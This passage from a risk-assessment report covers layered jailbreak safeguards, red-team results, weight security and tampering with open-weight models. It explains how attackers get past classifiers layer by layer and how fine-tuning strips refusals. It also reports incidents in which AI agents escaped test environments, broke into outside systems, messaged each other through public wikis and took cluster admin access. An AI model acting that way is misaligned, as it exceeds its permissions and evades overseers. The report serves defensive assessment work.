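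*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives some evidence on how much this matters. It compares two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation, with a linear probe. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the scores of the two external classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the larger external classifier. Combining the probe with that classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which probably makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. For the probe and classifier, though, equal weights did almost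 as well.

The result supports the advice to use layers that examine different things, but it doesn't give a value for β, because a correlation describes how similarly two classifiers rank all the attacks. An assessor needs to know how often both miss the same attack at the thresholds the developer uses.

The miss rates of two safeguards can't be multiplied when the second checks only what the first flags. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to an external classifier. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't send it, so the system misses at least as many attacks as the probe fails to escalate. With invented figures, if the probe fails to escalate 2% of attacks and the second stage lets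 through 10% of the rest, the system misses 11.8%, whereas multiplying the two rates would give 0.2%. The second stage reduces cost and false alarms, and it allows the developer to make the probe more sensitive than it could otherwise be.

A service can also weaken its safeguards by revealing which layer blocked a request, because an attacker may then be able to work on the layers one at a time. In the invented three-layer system with independent failures, an attacker who sees only a refusal needs about 1,000 tries on average to get past all three layers, but only about 30 if they can solve each layer separately, at about 10 tries per layer. The solutions may not combine so neatly in practice, but the example shows how feedback can undo much of the benefit of independent layers. A developer can limit the problem by giving the same response whichever layer blocked the request.

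Fine-tuning services, in which the developer hosts a copy of the model trained on a customer's examples, can weaken more than one safeguard at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that this kind of access may introduce vulnerabilities that are difficult to mitigate, though it gives no measurements specific to these services. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, as the inexpensive experiment on Llama 2 showed with downloaded weights. It also changes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe trained on the original model may become less reliable on the customer's copy. External classifiers are unaffected, and the developer can inspect the training examples, which it cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights. But an assessor who tests only the standard model learns little about how well the safeguards work on customers' copies.

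Other requests may pass through fewer safeguards than the developer's diagram shows. A monitor built to detect biological misuse may not catch a request for help with a cyberattack, and some interfaces lack certain safeguards. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, so the strength of safeguards elsewhere made no difference to those requests.

Finally, every layer depends on the software that connects it to the model. In the prototype that Sharma and colleagues built, a programming error let users receive part of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, so one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could have the same effect as jailbreaks. Testing the classifiers separately would not reveal such a fault. Failures by staff and in company procedures, covered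 in the next section, can also disable several layers.

### What tests of closed models have found

The most detailed public results concern Anthropic's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the work, counts 183 active participants. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten prohibited questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

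The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the researchers built a cheaper version and tested it automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. Of these, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. An assessor who combined the prototype's resistance to 3,000 hours of human attack with the cheaper version's small increases in refusals and computing costs would be describing a system that nobody had tested.

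The automated test does show a good way to score a second layer, which is to measure how often it misses attacks that beat the first. Dividing 4.4 by 86 suggests that the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that beat the model. That rate already includes any shared weakness that this set of attacks could reveal.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. The system held for five days, but then four participants got all eight answered. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the earlier test. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, testers will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. A clean result after several thousand hours is therefore good evidence that such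 jailbreaks are hard to find, but weak evidence that none exist.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems, including their own version of the original design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme | Live traffic refused | Computing cost, original design = 100 |
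|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing with one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The fall in cost is large and clear, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to establish that the production system is stronger than the two-stage system. If the two were equally vulnerable per attempt, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none in the production system about 48% of the time. Even at the original design's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The questions, rewards and guarded model also changed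 between rounds. Comparisons of false-refusal rates need similar care. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

The zero for the two-stage system also offers limited reassurance, because experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

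The institute's own testers also found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, according to its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. The effort required varied greatly. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's. Both attacks worked about equally well once found. The institute attributes such gains mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, because a model's general capability barely predicted how well it resisted attack.

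The improvement was also narrow. The institute chose biological misuse for the comparison because it is among the most heavily defended areas, and the same model was often much easier to attack in other areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these tests, the speaker said one model took about five hours of effort to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests. An assessor can't apply that figure to cyberattacks, or even to biological requests outside the set.

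*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much developers still differ. It reports tests of current models that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran in June and July 2026. The testers' toolkit generated 1,000 random combinations of known types of attack, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, a looser definition than Anthropic's.

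| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

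With the same safeguards in place, the share of combinations that were universal rose from 6% with random attacks to 77% with expert ones for Grok 4.5, and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A safeguard's miss rate therefore depends on the attacks used to measure it, and an assessor who uses random attacks will greatly underestimate the risk from a skilled attacker. The expert attacks were also more likely to work in several fields at once, so one discovery could raise the risk of chemical, radiological and cyber misuse together.

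The counts are probably too low, because the automated scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified and counted only 2% of the failures as successes. But Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a jailbreak they call universal might give an attacker less help than the unguarded model would.

Finding no successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them might still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they describe as more expensive but particularly effective against the strongest models.

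GPT-5.5 shows what such a test can miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model was released with the company's strongest set of safeguards. Using FAR.AI's toolkit, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the model. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify the final version, so Timm and colleagues may have tested a stronger system. The difference could equally be because the institute's experts adapted their attacks, which the toolkit did not do.

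### When imperfect layers still help

Even if skilled testers eventually defeat every system, safeguards can still reduce harm without stopping every attack. Some people give up after a few refusals, while others are delayed by weeks and may draw attention through repeated failures. Anthropic makes this point about its public demonstration, where it left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week and an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough. In normal use, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses they exposed. An attacker would also have to test an answer to find out whether it was right.

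Detection can make a large difference even when the layers share weaknesses. Suppose an attacker of the invented three-layer system keeps trying new attacks, each with a 1.07% chance of getting through. Without monitoring, the attacker eventually succeeds. If each blocked attempt carries a 2% chance that the developer notices and permanently stops the attacker, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is about 35%. If that 2% rises to 10%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. The layers let through the same share of attacks in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the developer noticing blocked attempts and stopping the attacker.

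This benefit depends on attackers having to make failed attempts that the developer can see. Someone who gets a working universal jailbreak from another person may succeed on the first request and never trigger an alarm. Monitoring also needs people who read the alerts and have the authority to act on them.

Delay matters most for long projects that need many answers, as the evasion-time calculation showed. Even then, it protects the public only if the attacker has no easier way to get the same help. FAR.AI's summary points out that people refused by one model will probably try others, and may be caught or give up before they find a weak one. If Grok 4.5 would give a particular attacker the same help as Claude Fable 5, Claude's stronger safeguards mostly change which service the attacker uses. If only the better-defended model can provide the help, its safeguards do delay the attacker. The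 AI Security Institute similarly argues for protecting the most capable models because strong safeguards can hold back cheap and widespread misuse long enough for governments and others to prepare.

Layered safeguards deserve the most credit when an inexperienced attacker is attempting a long project on a closely monitored service whose capabilities are hard to find elsewhere. An assessor should give them much less credit if the task is short, the attacker can use a shared jailbreak, or the model has weakly protected rivals.

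### Scoring the layers together

An assessor should test the complete system in the form users will get, and count how often an attack gets past every safeguard. When one layer blocks a request, the developer can also record what the other layers would have decided. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the later layers would also have caught the attack.

Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks on the invented system. Each of the three layers misses 100, and 14 attacks get past all three. If the layers failed independently, only about one attack would. Solving the beta-factor equation for a joint miss rate of 1.4% gives a β of about 0.13. The assessor can use the measured 1.4% for the current system and the estimated β to judge whether another similar layer would help. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test, so the test should include attacks by experts who know about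 all the layers and can adapt to them. Fine-tuned copies and less protected interfaces need separate tests.

If no attack gets past every layer in joint testing, the assessor should report the highest miss rate that the result can't rule out, instead of zero. If joint testing is impossible, the assessor has to assume a value for β, say so, and show how much the answer depends on it. In the invented extortion case from the first section, the unmitigated harm was $100 million a year. If each criminal tries only once and every blocked attempt fails, three layers that each miss 10% of attempts leave an expected harm of $0.1 million a year when their failures are independent. That rises to $1.1 million if β is 10% and $3 million if it is 30%. An assessor who reports only the $0.1 million figure is assuming that β is zero, and should justify that assumption.

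## How company procedures and weight security fail

A joint test shows how well a set of safeguards works at the time of the test. In an attack, the result also depends on how well the company's staff check customers' identities, read alerts, shut down tests that have gone wrong and keep thieves away from the weights. An assessor shouldn't give these procedures full credit just because the company has written them down, since staff can fail to carry them out, just as a classifier can miss things.

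Organisational measures have failure rates too, and an assessor can estimate them by asking four questions. Does the measure exist in practice as well as on paper? Does it cover the case at hand? Do staff carry it out in time? Will the company keep it when it becomes expensive? If the measure exists, the share of attackers it stops is

s = e × c × t × k

where e is the share it would stop under ideal conditions, c the share of cases it covers, t the chance that staff act in time in those cases, and k the chance that the company is still applying it. In an invented example, monitoring would stop 90% of attackers under ideal conditions. It covers 80% of traffic, staff respond in time to 70% of cases, and there is a 90% chance that the company keeps it running under commercial pressure. It then stops about 45% of attackers.

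Commercial pressure can lead a company to drop a safety measure, which removes it for every attacker at once, whereas a late response usually lets one attacker through. Dropping a measure may cause the same average harm as late responses, but it makes the worst years worse. The pressure is also likely to be strongest when a new model is unusually capable, which is when the measure matters most.

Companies publish few of these numbers. Most of the recent evidence comes from accidents in 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into other organisations' systems during tests or training. The accidents show how containment, monitoring and incident response worked when the companies needed them, but they do not measure the risk from criminals, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations.

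### Measures that miss some cases

Identity checks lose much of their value if some customers can avoid them. In the invented extortion example, vetting cuts criminals' attempts from 100 a year to 5. The expected harm is then $5 million, compared with $20 million for the public product with safeguards. Suppose a fifth of customers buy through a reseller that checks nobody. If criminals use the reseller as often as other customers do, 20 attempts come through it and 4 through the vetted route. The expected harm rises to $24 million, which makes the vetted product more dangerous than the public one. Real criminals would probably seek out the reseller, which would raise the harm further.

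A check at sign-up doesn't stop a customer from lending or selling the account later. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. The case suggests that a well-funded group can get past account checks thousands of times, though a novice with a small budget could hardly organise that many accounts.

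Monitoring can have similar gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on the cybersecurity tests where the break-in began.

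OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because during the investigation the company used hindsight to improve how well its monitoring recognised this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, they would be expected to do well on the incident that prompted them. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

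The tests also lacked other protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In a later experiment, the company found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An estimate of residual risk for the public service therefore doesn't apply to the same model inside the company.

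### Tests without safeguards

Tests without safeguards are safe only if the model can't reach anything real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that didn't meet this condition. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. While looking for fictional targets, three of the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

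The barrier existed only in the instructions, and neither company noticed. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 past test runs. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Four of the six came from the same exercise and affected the same organisation, so they were not independent, and the average rate is a poor guide to what will happen the next time someone configures a test wrongly.

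Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models generally believed that their targets were part of the exercise. This explanation fits the oldest model least well, because in all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued the attack anyway. Containment has to work whatever the model believes, so the missing barrier matters more for this part of the risk model than whether the failure was operational or one of alignment.

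Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts more continuously, improve its tools for investigating incidents and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also began discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the most dangerous version of a model may be the one the developer uses in its own tests, and an assessment that covers only the public service leaves out the risk from those tests.

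### Alerts that nobody acts on in time

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software service, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were again exchanging messages through the service, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

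The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI removed the agents' credentials, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

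OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand its significance. People and software had detected part of the problem, but the information did not reach those leaders, and more sensitive monitors would not have fixed that. This failure also weakens OpenAI's claim about what its current monitors would have achieved, since an extra day's warning helps only if someone uses it to stop the test.

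Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, and it is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

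A one-hour response would probably have been fast enough in July, when about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first access to Hugging Face's internal credentials. The one-month limit in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues would have been too long, so an assessor should set the required response time separately for each scenario. The new procedure also needs testing under realistic conditions, including many false alarms, because tired responders may dismiss a real alert if 99 of every 100 severe alerts are false.

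Staff can also classify an event in a way that puts it outside a procedure. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. When its agents used public wiki sites as message boards, the company saw this as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the activity in September, after Reuters had reported that agents had hijacked a German site. OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour.

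Even when a company recognises an incident, it may be slow to tell the victim. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

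| Incident (2026) | Unauthorised access | Company identifies its models' role | Company notifies the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said the response "was not good enough" and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. His explanation covers the last four weeks of the delay, but nearly eight weeks had already passed when OpenAI made its internal record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that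 OpenAI has since introduced immediate notification and regular updates, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

Prompt notification can reduce the harm from a break-in, because the victim can repair the weakness and look for other intruders, but it does not make the original break-in less likely. A risk model should count that benefit only from the day the right person is likely to read the warning. For Medicare, that was more than a day after OpenAI sent the warning.

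### Promises to pause

A company may also abandon a measure if keeping it would mean spending money or losing its lead over competitors. From 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards they would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

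Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might find the strictest requirements impossible to meet. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a public roadmap of nonbinding goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

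Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. People disagree about whether the update broke a promise. An Anthropic staff member notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The staff member concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with modestly stronger safeguards but objects that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

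On either view, an assessor shouldn't have counted the old pledge as certain. The company could withdraw it, and the chance of that depended partly on what competitors did. The first invented evasion-time example shows how much this chance can matter. The model adds 11.7 units of harm a year with working safeguards and 64.3 without them. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the safeguards fail completely, and the developer promises to restrict access if they do. Counting a full year of the higher harm whenever it breaks the promise, the expected added harm is

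11.7 + 0.2 × (1 − k) × 52.6

where k is the chance that the developer keeps its promise. If k is 50%, the result is 17.0 units. To stay below the threshold of 13 units, k has to be at least 88%.

Companies can still pause without a binding pledge. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable,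 but argues that developers need to slow down.

These decisions are evidence that k is above zero, but only for short pauses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do if investors punished a delay or if the necessary work took a year. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was almost three months early in meeting one goal, to have an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its bug-bounty participants do. But Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress, so meeting one that it already thought achievable also reveals little about how it would treat a goal that threatened its business.

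Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the November decision as a pause in general releases. While it lasts, such a pause keeps the public from misusing the new model. But the weights still exist inside the company, where staff may test the model and thieves may try to copy it.

### Who could steal the weights

A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes 38 types of attack that could be used to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security. Each level sets out which attackers a company should usually be able to stop.

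| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions, such as state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
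| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The probability of a theft depends not only on a company's security level (SL) but also on who wants the weights and how often they try. A company at SL3 might be unlikely to lose its weights to criminals but quite likely to lose them to a determined state. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

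Developers' statements in 2026 leave much of this uncertain. In February, Anthropic said it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025 and had been improving them since. At activation, the security part of ASL-3, the company's own standard, was meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. That made it closest to SL3, though not a full match. Anthropic's February roadmap also included "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of information security, which suggests that the company saw a gap between its current protections and what it might need. In an August post, OpenAI announced tighter control of access to weights but did not claim to meet a RAND level.

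Insiders are hard to stop because they already have some of the access an outsider would need to gain. A company can give fewer people access to the weights and require two of them to approve any use. It can also limit how quickly data leaves its servers. A large model's weights are so large that copying them out would then take a long time and might attract attention.

AI agents can now pose an insider threat too. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached secrets stored in the cloud. OpenAI does not report that they copied any weights, but a security team would take an employee gaining the same access without permission very seriously. Anthropic's roadmap includes a plan to search its AI development records for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

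Weights can leak without a break-in when a developer gives copies to other people. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French AI company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had provided for early access. The developer's own security could not prevent either leak, so an assessment of weight security has to include every host and customer that holds the weights.

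Companies also publish things by mistake. The company blog Digital Applied reports that Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished items in March 2026 and, five days later, the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Neither leak involved model weights, which companies usually protect more closely than website drafts or software packages, so these mistakes are weak evidence about the chance of a weight leak. They do show that a company with a strong interest in secrecy can make two serious publishing errors within a week.

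### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a technique called distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions, records its answers and trains another model to imitate them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic accused three companies of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges with it.

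A model trained to copy a closed model learns from it only through the answers the copier can collect. A classifier that blocks detailed answers about biological weapons therefore keeps those answers out of the copy's training data. General skills in reasoning or programming may still carry over, and the copier can add specialised knowledge from other sources. The copy has none of the original service's classifiers, bans or monitoring unless the copier builds its own. If the copier publishes the weights, neither the copier nor the original developer can control who uses them.

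Weight security does not prevent distillation. Identity checks, usage limits and monitoring for coordinated accounts can make it slower and more expensive. When these controls fail, attackers can get help from the model directly, and someone can distill it into a new model that other attackers can use later. An assessor who counts only the direct help underestimates both the value of effective account controls and the risk from weak ones.

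### Adding leaks to the risk estimate

If weights might leak, a closed model's expected harm is a weighted average of two cases:

R = (1 − q) × R(closed) + q × R(open)

Here q is the chance that the weights leak during the year, R(closed) the yearly harm the model adds while the weights stay secure, and R(open) the yearly harm it would add as an open-weight model. In the invented example, R(closed) is 11.7 units. R(open) is 61.0, a figure derived in the section on risk over time. With a 5% yearly chance of a leak, the added harm is

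0.95 × 11.7 + 0.05 × 61.0 = 14.2

The possibility of a leak raises the estimate above the threshold of 13 units. To get back below it without changing the safeguards, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a leak to about 2.6%. Better classifiers can also lower the estimate, but even if they reduced R(closed) to zero, a 5% chance of a leak would still add about 3 units a year.

The formula treats a leak as if it happened at the start of the year. A leak halfway through would do less harm that year, but the developer could not undo it the following year. If the chance of a leak is 5% each year, the chance that the weights have leaked reaches about 14% after three years. A thief may also leave no trace, and the developer would then keep reporting the lower risk figure for a model that was no longer closed.

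The formula also counts every theft of the weights as a public release. A criminal might sell them, while a state would more likely keep them. If only one theft in five led to publication, the 5% chance of theft would become a 1% chance of an open-weight release, and the added harm would be 12.2 units. That figure leaves out any harm a state might do with its private copy, because the invented example covers only novices.

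Distillation can enter as a third possibility. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone publishes a distilled copy that adds 30 units of harm a year. If a leak and a published copy don't occur in the same year, the expected added harm is

0.85 × 11.7 + 0.05 × 61.0 + 0.10 × 30 = 16.0

There are too few known leaks of advanced models to estimate q with confidence, and successful thefts may remain secret, so an assessor should report a range. In the version without distillation, values of q from 1% to 20% give between 12.2 and 21.6 units. The width of that range also depends on R(open). A developer could narrow the range, and reduce the damage from a leak, if it could build protections into the weights that a thief would find hard to remove.

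## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with their copy, changing its weights or internal workings so that its safeguards no longer hold. An attacker would have to steal a closed model's weights to do the same. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs safeguards that resist tampering from the day of release. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a safeguard durable if modifying the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is much harder than usual. Only durable safeguards deserve much credit against a determined attacker, though others can still reduce accidents and casual misuse.

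### Safeguards outside the model

Developers can't enforce classifiers and access controls on people who run the model themselves, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes. Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have still published screening programs to go with their open-weight models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, these programs can protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and they save work for companies that build products on the model. A company that makes a homework assistant, for example, has good reason to keep the screening program on.

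The credit a safeguard deserves therefore depends on who would cause the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model would cause 10 units of accidental harm a year through ordinary products and 60 units through deliberate misuse. Its filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, and 80% of products keep the filter. The filter would then prevent 7.2 of the 10 accidental units but almost none of the 60 from misuse, so total harm would fall by about a tenth.

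### Why refusal training is easy to remove

Refusal training remains in the released weights, but Qi and colleagues report that a few steps of further training can remove it. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a likely explanation from earlier research by Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A model that refuses a question may therefore still have all the capabilities needed to answer it.

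In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful tampering could make 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 combinations of settings for each kind, and kept the most harmful result. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They excluded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, their search could produce models that agreed to everything but had lost most of their ability, such as one whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

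Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models were no better protected. The scores are strong evidence that refusals disappear, but they don't measure how dangerous the resulting models are, because the grader rewarded convincing answers without testing whether they would work in practice. Measuring that danger requires the capability tests in the next section.

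Most attackers don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled person can do it for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For someone who downloads one of these models, evasion time is the time it takes to find the file.

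### Losing safety by accident

Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own documents or for a particular task. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also raised harm scores, with little loss of ability. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harm score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. They kept the most harmful settings in both cases, so a company that fine-tunes the model in an ordinary way would probably see a score below 0.35.

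When a company accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, people who never looked for a weakly protected model can end up using one. A customer of the company's chatbot might get a harmful answer that the original model would have refused to give, and the company might not know that its training caused this. The developer's tests of the original model don't apply to the fine-tuned copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess the range of models that others might make from a release, not just the released model. Companies can also help by repeating the safety tests after they fine-tune.

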